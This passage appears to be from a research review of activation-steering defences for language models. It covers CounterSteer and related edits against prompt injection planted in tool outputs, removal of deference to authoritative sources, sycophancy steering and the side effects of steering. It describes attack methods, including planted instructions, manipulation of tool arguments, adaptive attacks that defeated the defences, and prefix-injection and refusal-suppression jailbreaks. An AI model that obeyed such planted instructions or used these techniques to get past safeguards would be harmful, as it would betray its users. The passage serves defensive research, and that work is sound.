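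High scores on the safety tests can also be misleading. When Zeng and colleagues increased the steering strength, some attempts to hijack the model failed only because its output had become incoherent.

### Editing everything that a tool returns

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in a web page or email for an AI agent to read. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (March 2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue that planted instructions succeed when the model represents them as if they came from the user. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to recognise whether text came from a user or a tool.

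Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, developed a defence that weakens a related signal. For each model, he compared episodes in which it followed a planted instruction with matching ones in which it resisted, and computed the difference of means. CounterSteer subtracts this direction d from every token of every tool result, at three layers, and then restores the activation's original length:

u = h − ασd

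h' = ‖h‖u/‖u‖

Here σ is the standard deviation along d in the data used to find the direction, and α is the steering strength. If h = (3, 4), d = (1, 0) and ασ = 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4), and restoring the original length of 5 gives (0, 5). Restoring the length therefore changes the second component, even though it is perpendicular to the steering direction.

CounterSteer has no detector that an attacker could fool, but it edits harmless documents as heavily as dangerous ones. It doesn't directly edit the system prompt, the user's message or the model's own words. If a request involves no tool output, CounterSteer doesn't change the response.

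Russinovich tested five open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks with simulated email, banking and similar tools. The last column shows benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack, relative to the unsteered model:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Benign utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% → 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% → 7.2% | 94.1% |
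| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% → 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% → 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% → 5.0% | 100% |

GLM-4.5-Air has about 106 billion parameters, more than most models in steering research, but none of the five models is a frontier system. Llama's 100% result is weak evidence because the unsteered model completed only 13 to 15 of the 56 ordinary tasks.

gpt-oss-20b scored 85.2% with the original checker, which rejected answers with unusual Unicode spaces and dashes. After Russinovich converted these to ordinary characters and graded the answers again, the score rose to 94.4%. A person would barely notice the unusual characters, but they might affect a program that compares text exactly.

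The loss of utility was also larger on harder tasks. On AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark, gpt-oss-20b kept about 90% of its benign utility and GLM-4.5-Air kept 78.8%, although GLM-4.5-Air had lost none on AgentDojo.

### Choosing the dose

Russinovich tested each direction before deploying it. Subtracting the direction had to lower the rate at which the model followed planted instructions, and adding it had to raise that rate. Adding it raised the rate from 13.5% to 55.8% in Llama and from 62% to 83% in GLM-4.5-Air. Gemma passed only the subtraction test because it already followed all the test's planted instructions without steering, which left no room for an increase.

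Russinovich also rejected any dose that made the agent secure by stopping it from calling tools.

In Qwen3-30B, benign utility began to fall sharply just above the chosen steering strength of 12 standard deviations. A strength of 16 stopped somewhat more attacks but damaged the model's ability to act as an agent. In gpt-oss-20b, no strength with an established effect on attacks kept more than 95% of benign utility.

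Choosing a better direction might not prevent this loss of benign utility. On AgentDojo, steering gpt-oss-20b along two random directions at the same strength reduced benign utility more than the fitted direction did. Russinovich concludes that much of the loss comes from disturbing the activations this strongly in any direction. On another set of tasks, attacks succeeded 19.1% of the time with a random direction and 2.6% with the fitted one. But he compared the fitted direction with only six random ones, so the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.125).

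### Useful content in documents

An agent needs to use the facts in a document while ignoring its commands. To see how well CounterSteer separates the two, Russinovich placed ordinary test questions inside steered tool results. In gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on GSM8K didn't change, but multiple-choice accuracy fell by 10.8 points and the IFEval score by 15.2. The IFEval loss may partly reflect the method working as intended, since IFEval questions consist of instructions and CounterSteer weakens instructions in tool results.

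Some users want the agent to follow such instructions, for example when they ask it to work through a to-do list in an email. In 36 of the AgentDojo cases, the user asked the agent to follow instructions in a document. For gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich's counts imply that steering reduced the number of successful attacks from 29 to 14 in these cases and from 55 to 0 in the other 141.

With CounterSteer, the model therefore still follows a document's instructions when the user asks it to, but apparently less often. That is good for security when an attacker wrote the instructions. The model might also follow legitimate instructions less often, although these attack counts don't measure that.

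Steering preserved the facts fairly well. When gpt-oss-20b summarised harmless web pages, a judge model rated 38.5% of the steered responses as equivalent to the unsteered ones. When the unsteered model was run again, 46.2% of its responses were rated equivalent to those from the first run, so most of the apparent loss was ordinary variation in wording. Across four sets of tasks in two models, steered responses scored about 7 to 9 points below the repeated unsteered ones.

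Deleting suspicious documents can leave a model worse at the user's tasks than steering does. PromptGuard-2, a classifier that removes suspected attacks, preserved all of gpt-oss-20b's benign utility on AgentDojo, so an evaluation without attacks would not have shown its main drawback. When a document contained both an attack and information the user needed, the filter removed both. Under attack, the model's score on the user's own tasks was 0.31 with the filter, 0.55 without any defence and 0.72 with CounterSteer.

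### Editing only above a benign mean

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested a more selective edit. They measured the average component μ along a steering direction d on harmless prompts, and changed an activation only if its component exceeded that average:

h' = h − λ max(0, h·d − μ)d

Suppose d = (1, 0) and μ = 2. The activation (1, 4) stays the same. The activation (3, 4) exceeds the mean by 1 along d, so with λ = 1 it becomes (2, 4).

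The main tests used λ = 32, which would turn (3, 4) into (−29, 4). At that strength, the edit pushes an activation far below the benign mean even if it started only slightly above it. Because the threshold is the benign mean, the edit may also change about half of harmless activations, as with activation capping. The side effects could still be small, partly because the edit usually acts on a single token, often the last one before the model takes an action.

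The clearest result comes from a test of tool arguments, the details an agent passes to a tool, such as the address for an email. Qwen2.5-7B received a harmless request and a tool result containing a malicious value for one argument. Steering reduced use of the malicious value from 88.2% to 12.4%. It also lowered the rate of correct arguments on clean tool results from 92.5% to 91.2%, and the share of calls in a valid format fell from 98.1% to 97.6%.

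The reduction was smaller on AgentDojo. Yu and colleagues estimated a separate direction for each set of tasks by comparing episodes where attacks succeeded with episodes where they failed. Steering Qwen2.5-7B lowered the attack success rate from 34.6% to 21.2% on tasks in the messaging app Slack, and from 31.2% to 18.8% on office tasks. Benign utility changed by less than 2 points.

The small loss in benign utility depends on a good estimate of the direction. With 240 training episodes, the Slack direction lowered attack success by 13.4 points and benign utility by 1.6. Directions based on only 8 episodes lowered attack success by 2.1 points and benign utility by 5.2, so a developer with little data could lose more utility and get less protection.

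The benign tasks may also have been easy. Yu and colleagues report 94.8% benign utility for Llama 3.1 8B in one AgentDojo test, while the same model, unsteered, completed about a quarter of its tasks in Russinovich's study. The two studies must have used very different tasks or scoring. A small loss on tasks that a model almost always completes is weak evidence of how much it would lose on harder ones.

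These results also don't show how well the defence resists an attacker who adapts to it. In Llama, steering with a fixed direction left the success rate of adaptive attacks essentially unchanged (26.3% before, 27.4% after). CounterSteer has a similar weakness with tool arguments. On fixed web-page attacks, it reduced manipulation of tool arguments by 86% in gpt-oss-20b, the same relative reduction as in Yu and colleagues' test. But when Russinovich searched for wordings that would get past the defence, he manipulated the arguments in 13 of 18 cases. The same search made the model call a tool of the attacker's choosing in only 3 of 18.

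### Reading a role without being able to change it

One possible defence against role confusion is to find where the model distinguishes instructions from data and edit the activations there. Yu and colleagues show that this can fail because a classifier can recognise a role at layers where editing the activations doesn't change what the model does.

To check that a probe recognised the role and not the formatting, the prompts presented the same command sometimes as an instruction to execute and sometimes as text to summarise, with and without quotation marks. The hardest test reversed the relation between role and quotation marks after training, and the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still achieved an AUROC of 0.924. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen instruction above a randomly chosen piece of data, so guessing would give 0.5. In an easier test on tool output, a probe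 separated the two roles perfectly as early as layer 4.

They then tested whether changing the role component would change an action. They took 100 pairs of requests, one that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator. They copied all or part of the activation at the final token from one run into the other, and checked whether the model now chose the other tool:

| Layer | Whole activation copied | Only the role component | Everything except the role component |
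|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Copying the role component never changed the choice of tool up to layer 16, but changed it in 82% of pairs at layer 18. A developer who steered at the first layer where a probe works well would therefore have edited much too early a layer.

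The table also limits what the experiment can show about roles. Copying the whole activation also had no effect at the early layers, so the failure there isn't specific to the role component. The final token may not yet contain the information about the tool at those layers, and later layers could still read the original request from earlier tokens.

Given the large effects at later layers, the direction probably carries information about the action as well as the role. Both requests in each pair were legitimate instructions from the user, so they had the same role, and copying the component along a direction that represented only role should have made little difference. The paper acknowledges that the test measures sensitivity to an edit along this direction and does not isolate a difference in role.

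Russinovich found a similar gap with other directions. One of them separated attacks clearly, but steering along it left their success rate at about 30%. The direction that distinguishes users from tools affected attacks in gpt-oss-20b but not in Qwen3-30B. In gpt-oss-20b, planted text that the probe scored as more user-like was also more likely to succeed, as role confusion predicts. In Qwen3-30B, the probe's score didn't predict success. Role confusion therefore seems to explain attack success better in some models than in others, and an accurate probe can suggest an edit to try but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

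### Directions that work for only one channel

Yu and colleagues found that directions transferred poorly between channels, their term for the source of the text, such as a tool's output, a Slack message or the agent's stored memory. This makes it harder to use one direction to protect against planted instructions wherever they appear, as a developer would prefer to do.

The direction estimated from controlled tool outputs lowered attack success on tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but barely changed it on Slack and memory. A direction estimated from memory lowered attack success on memory from 62.4% to 18.5%, but had little effect on tool outputs.

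Some of these comparisons change both the setting and the way the direction was built. The Slack direction came from successful and failed attacks, while the tool-output direction came from text labelled as instruction or data. The comparison between Slack and office tasks is cleaner because the researchers built both directions in the same way. The Slack direction lowered attack success on office tasks only from 31.2% to 30.5%, and the office direction lowered it on Slack tasks from 34.6% to 32.2%.

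The probe could still detect role across channels after Yu and colleagues removed the part of the activations that identified the channel, with AUROC falling only from 0.972 to 0.958. The model seems to have a general signal for whether text is an instruction, but the edits that stop attacks depend on something more specific.

A developer therefore needs a separate direction, and a separate test of its side effects, for each channel. Yu and colleagues report the side effects of individual directions on benign tasks, but the combined effect may not equal their sum if an agent reads email, web pages and stored memories in the same task.

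### Which cost matters where

The best edit depends partly on the application. CounterSteer doesn't affect a chatbot without tools, because there is no tool output to edit. V-Steer could affect any request to that chatbot, and its simple version weakens even questions that don't conflict with anything. In an agent that mostly reads documents, CounterSteer is more likely to interfere. Neither method is meant to correct misplaced source authority, where the model believes a false claim from a trusted source.

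Small errors add up over the tool calls in a long task, as they do over the tokens in a long answer. If a task requires five correct calls and errors are independent, the drop in argument accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured lowers an agent's chance of completing it from 68% to 63%.

Protection can also weaken over a long task. When Yu and colleagues edited one token at layer 24, attacks succeeded in 25% of one-step episodes and 84% of episodes with three or more steps. Editing the whole tool output at that layer lowered the overall attack success rate from 54% to 32%. But the wider edit also changes useful text, and the paper doesn't report its effect on benign tasks.

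Completion rates can also hide some of the side effects. In Yu and colleagues' synthetic tests, overly cautious wording or an incomplete tool argument triggered an automatic retry in about 4% of the steered episodes. They counted the task as a success if the retry worked, so benign utility did not fall even though the agent took longer. A retry is harmless when the agent is looking up the weather, but it could repeat an action such as a payment if the first attempt had already gone through.

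## Removing deference to authoritative sources

Models can give too much weight to factual claims from sources that sound reliable. In September 2026, Kumar and Chopra tried to reduce this by steering five open-weight models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, and four accepted fewer false claims. They detected no loss of general ability, but their tests could have missed a sizeable one. They also did not check whether the steered models could still learn from a source that was right.

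### Three versions of each question

Each trivia question came with two possible answers, and the model replied in one short sentence. The neutral version contained nothing else. The correct-source version added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is Uranus", and the wrong-source version added the same note with Saturn instead.

In seven of eight models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, the wrong note changed 45 to 88% of answers that had been correct in the neutral version. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, changed only 0.6%. In every open-weight model, a hedged note ("One source suggests…") had less effect than the verified-source note, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the changes.

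The authority direction combines two shifts in average activations, one from neutral prompts to correct-source prompts and one from neutral prompts to wrong-source prompts. Suppose the averages are (1, 1) for neutral prompts, (5, 3) for correct-source prompts and (5, −1) for wrong-source prompts. The shifts are then (4, 2) and (4, −2), which add up to (8, 0) and give the direction (1, 0). The second number in each shift depends on whether the endorsed answer is true, and it cancels out in the sum.

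Before removing the authority direction, Kumar and Chopra subtracted its overlap with the assistant persona direction. A chat model might accept the note because it is acting as a cooperative assistant, so an edit that weakened this persona could lower compliance but might also make the model a worse assistant in general. The correction was small, since the cosine between the two directions was always between −0.06 and 0.06. In the four models where authority removal worked, removing the persona direction alone changed compliance by at most about 1 point. At a different layer of OLMo-2, however, it lowered compliance by 70 points.

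*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) built its direction by comparing answers written in the style of a professor with answers written in the style of a high-school student. Neither set contained an endorsement, so the direction can't simply represent the presence of one. But subtracting the direction might make the model's own writing less expert.

### Fewer false claims accepted

The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer that the source endorsed, before and after removal. For PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Kumar and Chopra reused the directions from trivia.

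| Model | Trivia | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 42.7% → 5.2% | 57.3% → 4.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 59.9% → 44.0% | 87.6% → 73.0% |
| OLMo-3.1 | 83.4% → 64.0% | 96.2% → 78.0% |
| OLMo-2 | 82.8% → 53.3% | 89.0% → 66.5% |
| Gemma-4 | 58.7% → 55.8% | 97.7% → 97.1% |

Only Qwen3.5 became hard to mislead. In Gemma-4, the direction seemed to track whether the prompt contained an endorsement without controlling whether the model followed it.

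These figures may understate the effect of removal. In a control experiment, Kumar and Chopra removed almost the same direction at other layers, leaving out only a small part related to emotional tone. Wrong answers on trivia fell from 57.0% to 5.0% in GPT-OSS and from 84.5% to 12.3% in OLMo-3.1.

The automatic grading counted some answers as recovered when they still contained the error. For example, OLMo-3.1 wrote that Barack Obama was born in 1959, then added an answer marker and the correct year, 1961. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge the problem but don't report how common it was.

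### What the capability checks could detect

Kumar and Chopra tested each model on 300 MMLU-Pro questions and 200 GSM8K problems. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, unsteered | Change | GSM8K, unsteered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 60.7% | −1.1 (−8.9 to +6.7) | 46.5% | −4.0 (−13.6 to +5.7) |
| GPT-OSS | 52.4% | −1.9 (−10.0 to +6.2) | 88.5% | +0.5 (−5.8 to +6.8) |
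| OLMo-3.1 | 44.3% | 0.0 (−7.9 to +7.9) | 26.5% | −0.5 (−9.1 to +8.1) |
| OLMo-2 | 34.7% | −0.3 (−7.9 to +7.2) | 12.0% | 0.0 (−6.5 to +6.5) |
| Gemma-4 | 59.3% | +0.1 (−7.7 to +8.0) | 52.0% | −1.5 (−11.2 to +8.2) |

Every interval includes zero, but the lower ends are losses of roughly 6 to 14 points. For OLMo-2, which solved only 12% of the GSM8K problems to begin with, a loss of 6.5 points would be more than half its score. The intervals are as wide as they would be for two independent sets of questions, so a paired analysis of the same answers would probably have narrowed them.

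The largest estimated loss was 4 points on GSM8K, in Qwen3.5, the model where removal worked best. Removing the persona direction from the same model didn't change its score. The loss amounts to eight problems and could easily be chance, but the test is worth repeating with more problems.

Kumar and Chopra also didn't measure general ability under the most effective edits. For GPT-OSS and OLMo-3.1, they tested the layers used for the main results, not the layers where removal almost eliminated wrong answers. For Gemma-4, they used a different layer and strength from those in the main experiment.

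Neither test measures simple recall of facts, and a related experiment suggests that this is a serious omission. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, steered Llama 3.1 8B against sycophancy. Its accuracy rose slightly on MMLU-Pro, from 46.4% to 48.1%, but fell from 62.4% to 21.6% on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions. The steering barely reduced sycophancy, as users' false suggestions or doubts still changed the model's answers 55.0% of the time, down from 57.4%. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 3 points on TriviaQA under the same kind of steering.

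Shapira and colleagues steered along a sycophancy direction, and they don't say whether Llama gave more false answers or declined more often. Their result therefore shows that a stable MMLU-Pro score can't rule out damage to recall, but not that removing deference to authority causes such damage. Kumar and Chopra also don't report testing fluency or instruction following after removal.

### Whether correct sources still help

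Kumar and Chopra state that their experiment doesn't test whether the steered models still benefit from correct sources. The way they built the direction gives some reason to expect that the models benefit less, because the edit treats true and false endorsements the same way. In the two-number example, removing (1, 0) sets the first number to zero for both correct-source and wrong-source prompts.

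The effect of removing deference on accuracy depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without help and has a source that is right 90% of the time. If it always accepts the source's answer, it gets 90 right. If steering makes it ignore the source, it gets only 60 right, even though it no longer accepts any of the source's false claims. Ideally, it would keep its own 60 correct answers and use the source for the other 40, which would give 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 96 correct answers.

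Because each question has only two answers, a model that had learned to avoid whatever the source endorsed would choose the correct answer on every wrong-source prompt. Its score would look like recovered knowledge, but it would choose the wrong answer whenever the source was right. Kumar and Chopra had correct-source prompts that could check for this, but they report no results for them after removal.

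A better experiment would use open questions and first record which ones the unsteered model answers correctly without a source. The researcher would then add a false claim to each question the model got right and count how often the answer changes, and add a true claim to each question it got wrong and count the corrections. The researcher would do this both with and without steering. Successful steering would reduce the number of answers changed by false claims while preserving the corrections. Running the questions without added claims on the steered model would show whether steering had damaged the model's own knowledge.

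Kumar and Chopra propose a similar follow-up with tools. A researcher would keep a tool's claim fixed while changing the source it is attributed to, then separately change whether the claim is true. Running this test in an environment such as AgentDojo would also show whether a changed answer affects the agent's later actions.

Even with this design, it isn't clear that a model should reject every false claim from a reliable source. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the evidence available to the model at the time. A note that falsely claims verification looks just like an honest one, so the model can only check the claim against its own knowledge. It would therefore help to report results separately for questions the unsteered model answered confidently and questions on which it guessed.

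Ma, Zou and colleagues ran much of this experiment for sycophancy in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026). They challenged models' correct answers without giving evidence, and responded to wrong answers with a passage supporting the right one. In four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, the directions for yielding to pressure and for updating on evidence had a typical cosine similarity of about 0.6.

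Ma and colleagues then steered the models on TruthfulQA with 36 combinations of model, component and objective. Only 5 combinations increased correct updating both when the evidence came as a reference note and when it came as the user's own claim, without increasing yielding to pressure. When they removed the overlap between the two directions, the number rose to 10. The standard is demanding, because a method that only preserved correct updating would fail it, but the results suggest that removing the overlap helps only in some models.

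Shapira and colleagues provide the closest evidence on reliable sources. In two open-weight models, prompts and steering meant to reduce sycophancy also made the models less willing to adopt answers from experts, textbooks and tools. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.90. The model had initially answered half of the questions incorrectly, and each of these was paired with a correct claim.

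In each model, they also set to zero 1,000 weights chosen for their role in sycophancy. In Llama, this reduced the log-odds shift towards a reliable source's answer by 53% when the answer was correct and by 40% when it was wrong. Although this edit changed weights instead of activations, it shows that a model can become worse at accepting corrections while its accuracy on most general tests stays close to normal.

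The pattern may extend to frontier models, though these tests did not involve steering them. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. A model that looks better at resisting false claims may therefore just be harder to persuade in general.

The size of the loss may depend on how the prompt is written. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that steering against sycophancy reduced agreement with correct statements by 30% under neutral wording but only 3% under casual wording. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reported that a similar effect on self-correction depends on how long the reply can be. Since Kumar and Chopra asked for one short sentence, longer replies might give different results.

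### Why similar directions had different effects

Many developers already try to make models less sycophantic, so it would be convenient if the same edit reduced deference to sources. To test this, Kumar and Chopra attributed the same wrong answer either to a verified source or to a user claiming to be an expert. They computed one direction from each set of prompts by subtracting the neutral average. The source and user directions had cosines of 0.90 to 0.99, but removing them had quite different effects:

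| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answers from sources accepted | Wrong answers from users accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| | User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 points | +8.4 points |
| | User | −9.4 points | −16.1 points |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 points | −37.2 points |
| | User | 0.0 points | −33.8 points |

Kumar and Chopra suggest that the source and user directions mostly represent the presence of an endorsement, while a small remaining part represents who made it. Suppose the source direction is (0.98, 0.2) and the user direction is (0.98, −0.2), where the first number stands for the endorsement and the second for the speaker. Their cosine is about 0.92. If a source prompt shifts the activation by 10 units along the source direction, the shift is (9.8, 2).

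Removing the source direction takes away the whole shift, but removing the user direction leaves about (0.8, 3.8). Most of the shared part disappears, while the source-specific part almost doubles. If the model's deference to sources depends mainly on the source-specific part, removing the user direction will do little to reduce it. This could also explain why removing the source direction from GPT-OSS slightly increased its deference to users.

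A separate experiment supports this account. Kumar and Chopra took the difference between the source and user shifts and subtracted what the two had in common. In the example, this would leave the direction (0, 1). Moving activations along the resulting direction from source towards user, with the text unchanged, closed 55 to 61% of the gap in compliance between the two kinds of prompt. But they did not isolate the shared part, and they regard this account as an interpretation.

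The separation between the source and user directions is also incomplete. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. This side effect might be welcome when the user is wrong, but the model might also accept fewer valid corrections.

Adding the authority direction also had the side effect of making the models more likely to eventually give in when a user kept asserting something false. The rate rose from 39% to 91% of such conversations in GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5. Part of the increase in GPT-OSS may be due to a loss of fluency. In one published conversation, the steered model fell into repetitive loops, and the judge counted any reply that didn't correct the false premise as acceptance.

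### From one task to another

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether an authority direction from one task works on another. Each prompt contained a false claim, such as that grass is purple, followed by a question about the colour. In a high-authority version, the grass was "definitely" purple, while in a low-authority version, the claim was described as an unverified rumour. They computed the direction from separate prompts in which the claim was true, so the direction couldn't simply represent a conflict with the model's knowledge.

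In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction to low-authority prompts raised the model's rate of following the false claim from 0.14 to 0.76. Subtracting it from high-authority prompts lowered the rate from 0.90 to 0.06. These rates come from comparing the model's scores for twelve colour words, so they would not reveal damage to longer text.

For the transfer test, Shih and colleagues used a gentler edit. They took the high- and low-authority versions of the same prompt and exchanged only the components along the direction v. If h is the activation being edited and g is the activation from the other version,

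h' = h + (g·v − h·v)v

With v = (1, 0), h = (3, 4) and g = (7, 2), the result is (7, 4). They repeated the exchange at eight layers. If H and L are the rates of following the claim in the high- and low-authority versions, and H' and L' are the rates after the exchange, then

gap closure = ((L' − L) + (H − H')) / (H − L)

A complete exchange of the two rates would score 200%, because the formula adds both changes. The second task asked what objects are made of:

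| Direction learned on | Gap closed on colours | Gap closed on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 73.6% | 8.5% |
| Materials | 21.4% | 57.4% |

On materials, the native direction moved each rate by an average of 16 percentage points, while the colour direction moved it by about 2. The best of eight control directions closed 4.3% of the gap, so the colour direction was only slightly better than a direction unrelated to authority. Shih and colleagues did not repeat the stronger, additive steering across these tasks. Stronger steering with the colour direction might have worked better, but it might also have caused more side effects.

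The component values transferred much better than the direction. When Shih and colleagues inserted values from colour prompts along the direction learned on materials, they closed 68% of the gap. A developer might therefore be able to reuse a target value on a new task but would need to re-estimate the direction.

Using more directions made the edit stronger without making it more specific. Adding a second direction roughly doubled the effect on new colour questions. But pairs of directions computed from shuffled authority labels had at least as large an effect in all 99 trials, so the stronger edit probably changed more than the model's response to authority.

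Kumar and Chopra's directions transferred well from trivia to PIQA, at least in Qwen3.5, possibly because they took most of their directions from tokens in the endorsement. Shih and colleagues instead used the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to name a colour or a material. Neither study tested this explanation, but the effect did vary with the endorsement's location. Removing the source direction lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 57 to 70 points when the endorsement was in a note, but by only 20 to 31 points when it was in a system message or a retrieved document.

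A direction can detect authority on a new task without controlling how the model responds to it, as with the role probes that Yu and colleagues tested. Directions found on questions about US states detected authority almost perfectly on questions about countries, and vice versa (AUROC of at least 0.995). But swapping components along these directions changed how often the model followed the claim by less than 4 percentage points, compared with natural gaps of 45 to 49 points. The experiment edited one layer at a time, so editing several layers together might have had more effect.

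Poor transfer can also make an intervention look safer than it is. An edit that reduces deference to authority may leave GSM8K scores unchanged because the problems contain no source claims, but it could still make the model ignore a correct figure in a retrieved report. Before using a direction on a new task, developers should therefore test on that task whether it reduces acceptance of false claims and whether the model still uses true ones.

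## Forecasting side effects before steering

Testing a steered model on every behaviour that might change takes a lot of work, and a developer can easily leave out the one that matters. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tried to predict side effects from text written by the unsteered model. They steered three open-weight models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards dozens of behaviours, measured how much steering towards each one changed the others, and compared the forecasts with the results. The forecasts ranked side effects better than a comparison of steering directions did, but not well enough to replace testing.

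### Sixty-seven behaviours in three models

The study covers 67 behaviours in seven groups: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. Several are close to refusal, authority or instruction following. Refusal strictness means declining a borderline request or hedging the answer heavily. Format adherence means following a required format exactly, and evidence-boundedness means claiming no more than the evidence supports. Context faithfulness means answering only from a supplied text, which is similar to treating that text as an authority. The 67 behaviours do not include fluency or factual accuracy.

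For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues wrote about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it, and took the difference of means. They tested the resulting directions in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, adding each one at a single layer in the first half of the model. They counted a direction as valid only if it changed its target behaviour in the intended way, which left 52 directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. Behaviours without a valid direction stayed in the study as possible side effects.

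A side effect can only show up if the prompt gives it an opportunity. A request for a scene about an astronaut, for instance, says little about refusal. Ong and colleagues therefore used six sets of 16 prompts:

- ambiguous requests, such as "Book me a flight"
- coding problems
- questions about a supplied document
- messages from upset users
- creative writing tasks
- borderline-harmful requests, some of them harmless but alarming

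Before the main experiment, the researchers found the widest range of steering strengths at which each direction raised the text's perplexity under the unsteered model by at most 20% and did not make the text too repetitive. The limits were between 0.8 and 6% of the typical activation length in Gemma-3-4B, between 2 and 10% in Gemma-3-12B, and between 30 and 80% in Qwen.

Within each range, they tested five evenly spaced strengths and sampled four responses at each, or 20 responses per prompt. With 96 prompts and 67 behaviours, they generated about 128,000 steered responses per model. Generating and scoring these took roughly 200 hours per model on a single GPU.

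The judge, Gemma-4-31B, rated nearly all the behaviours from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If it gave a 60% probability to a rating of 2 and 40% to a rating of 3, the score was 2.4. This method can detect changes too small to alter the most likely rating. Qwen-3.6-27B, a second judge from another model family, rescored some of the responses, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with Gemma's.

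### The cross-effect matrix

A cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. To fill an entry, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes over all prompts. They then multiplied the average by the width of the steering range:

effect of i on j = (width of range for i) × (average slope of j's score)

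Suppose a developer steers towards thoroughness at strengths from −0.02 to 0.02, and the average score for uncertainty disclosure rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4. The slope is 0.4/0.04 = 10, and multiplying it by the range of 0.04 gives an effect of 0.4 points. A negative entry would mean the score fell as steering increased.

After correction for multiple testing, 33% of the entries were significant in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen, so the average direction had 22 to 33 detectable side effects. Most were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the design could detect effects as small as 0.10 to 0.12 points. In the two larger models, however, the strongest tenth exceeded 0.75 points.

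The effects were far from independent, with one pattern accounting for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. This pattern ranged from short, minimal answers to answers with unprompted suggestions, examples and background. Many directions unrelated to length therefore changed how much the model elaborated. Response length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding long answers. Between 43 and 50% of the significant effects came mostly from something other than this pattern.

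Refusal-related directions varied widely in their side effects. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards detecting harmful intent affected only 9 other behaviours, while steering towards initiative affected 36. But the largest side effect in that model came from a direction for explaining clearly why a request is declined or restricted, which raised initiative by 1.09 points and also lowered the punchiness of advertising copy by 0.89. The paper doesn't separately report how refusal-related directions affected format adherence or evidence-boundedness, although the released matrices include both behaviours.

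### When one behaviour raises another but not the reverse

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A thorough answer has room for caveats, while a model that keeps stressing its uncertainty may cover less of the topic.

Such reversals, in which the two effects had opposite signs, occurred in 18 to 26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other (39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen). Most passed a stricter test that required both effects to hold up together (all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 that could be tested in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of the 53 in Qwen).

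No similarity score can predict both effects in such a pair. The cosine between the directions for thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure is the same whichever comes first:

cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = cos(vⱼ, vᵢ)

If a developer takes a positive cosine to mean that steering either behaviour will raise the other, the prediction will be right for one effect and wrong for the other. Any other symmetric measure has the same problem.

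Asymmetry explains only part of the problem, though. A symmetric score must get one sign wrong in each reversed pair, but it could get every other sign right. If 18 to 26% of mutually significant pairs are reversed, the best possible symmetric score would correctly predict 87 to 91% of the signs across all mutually significant pairs.

Actual cosines fell far short of that potential. For behaviours left out of the fit, the ordinary cosine explained 6% of the variance in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. Whitening, which corrects for activations varying more in some directions than in others, raised this to 22 and 23% in the Gemma models but worsened the predictions in Qwen. A developer would need the measured side effects to know whether to use whitening.

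### The dispute over the refusal cosine

The cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction is a safety check that takes little compute. A negative cosine suggests that the vector pushes activations away from refusal and will weaken the model's safeguards. Li and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this check. They computed vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and hallucination, in six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how the jailbreak success rate changed with steering strength.

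The table shows the correlation between the refusal cosine and the change in attack success. If the check works, the correlation should be negative, because vectors that point towards refusal should make attacks less successful. The prefix injection attack tells the model to begin with an agreeable sentence, and the refusal suppression attack forbids apologies and words such as "cannot".

| Model | Harmful request alone | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
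|---|---|---|---|
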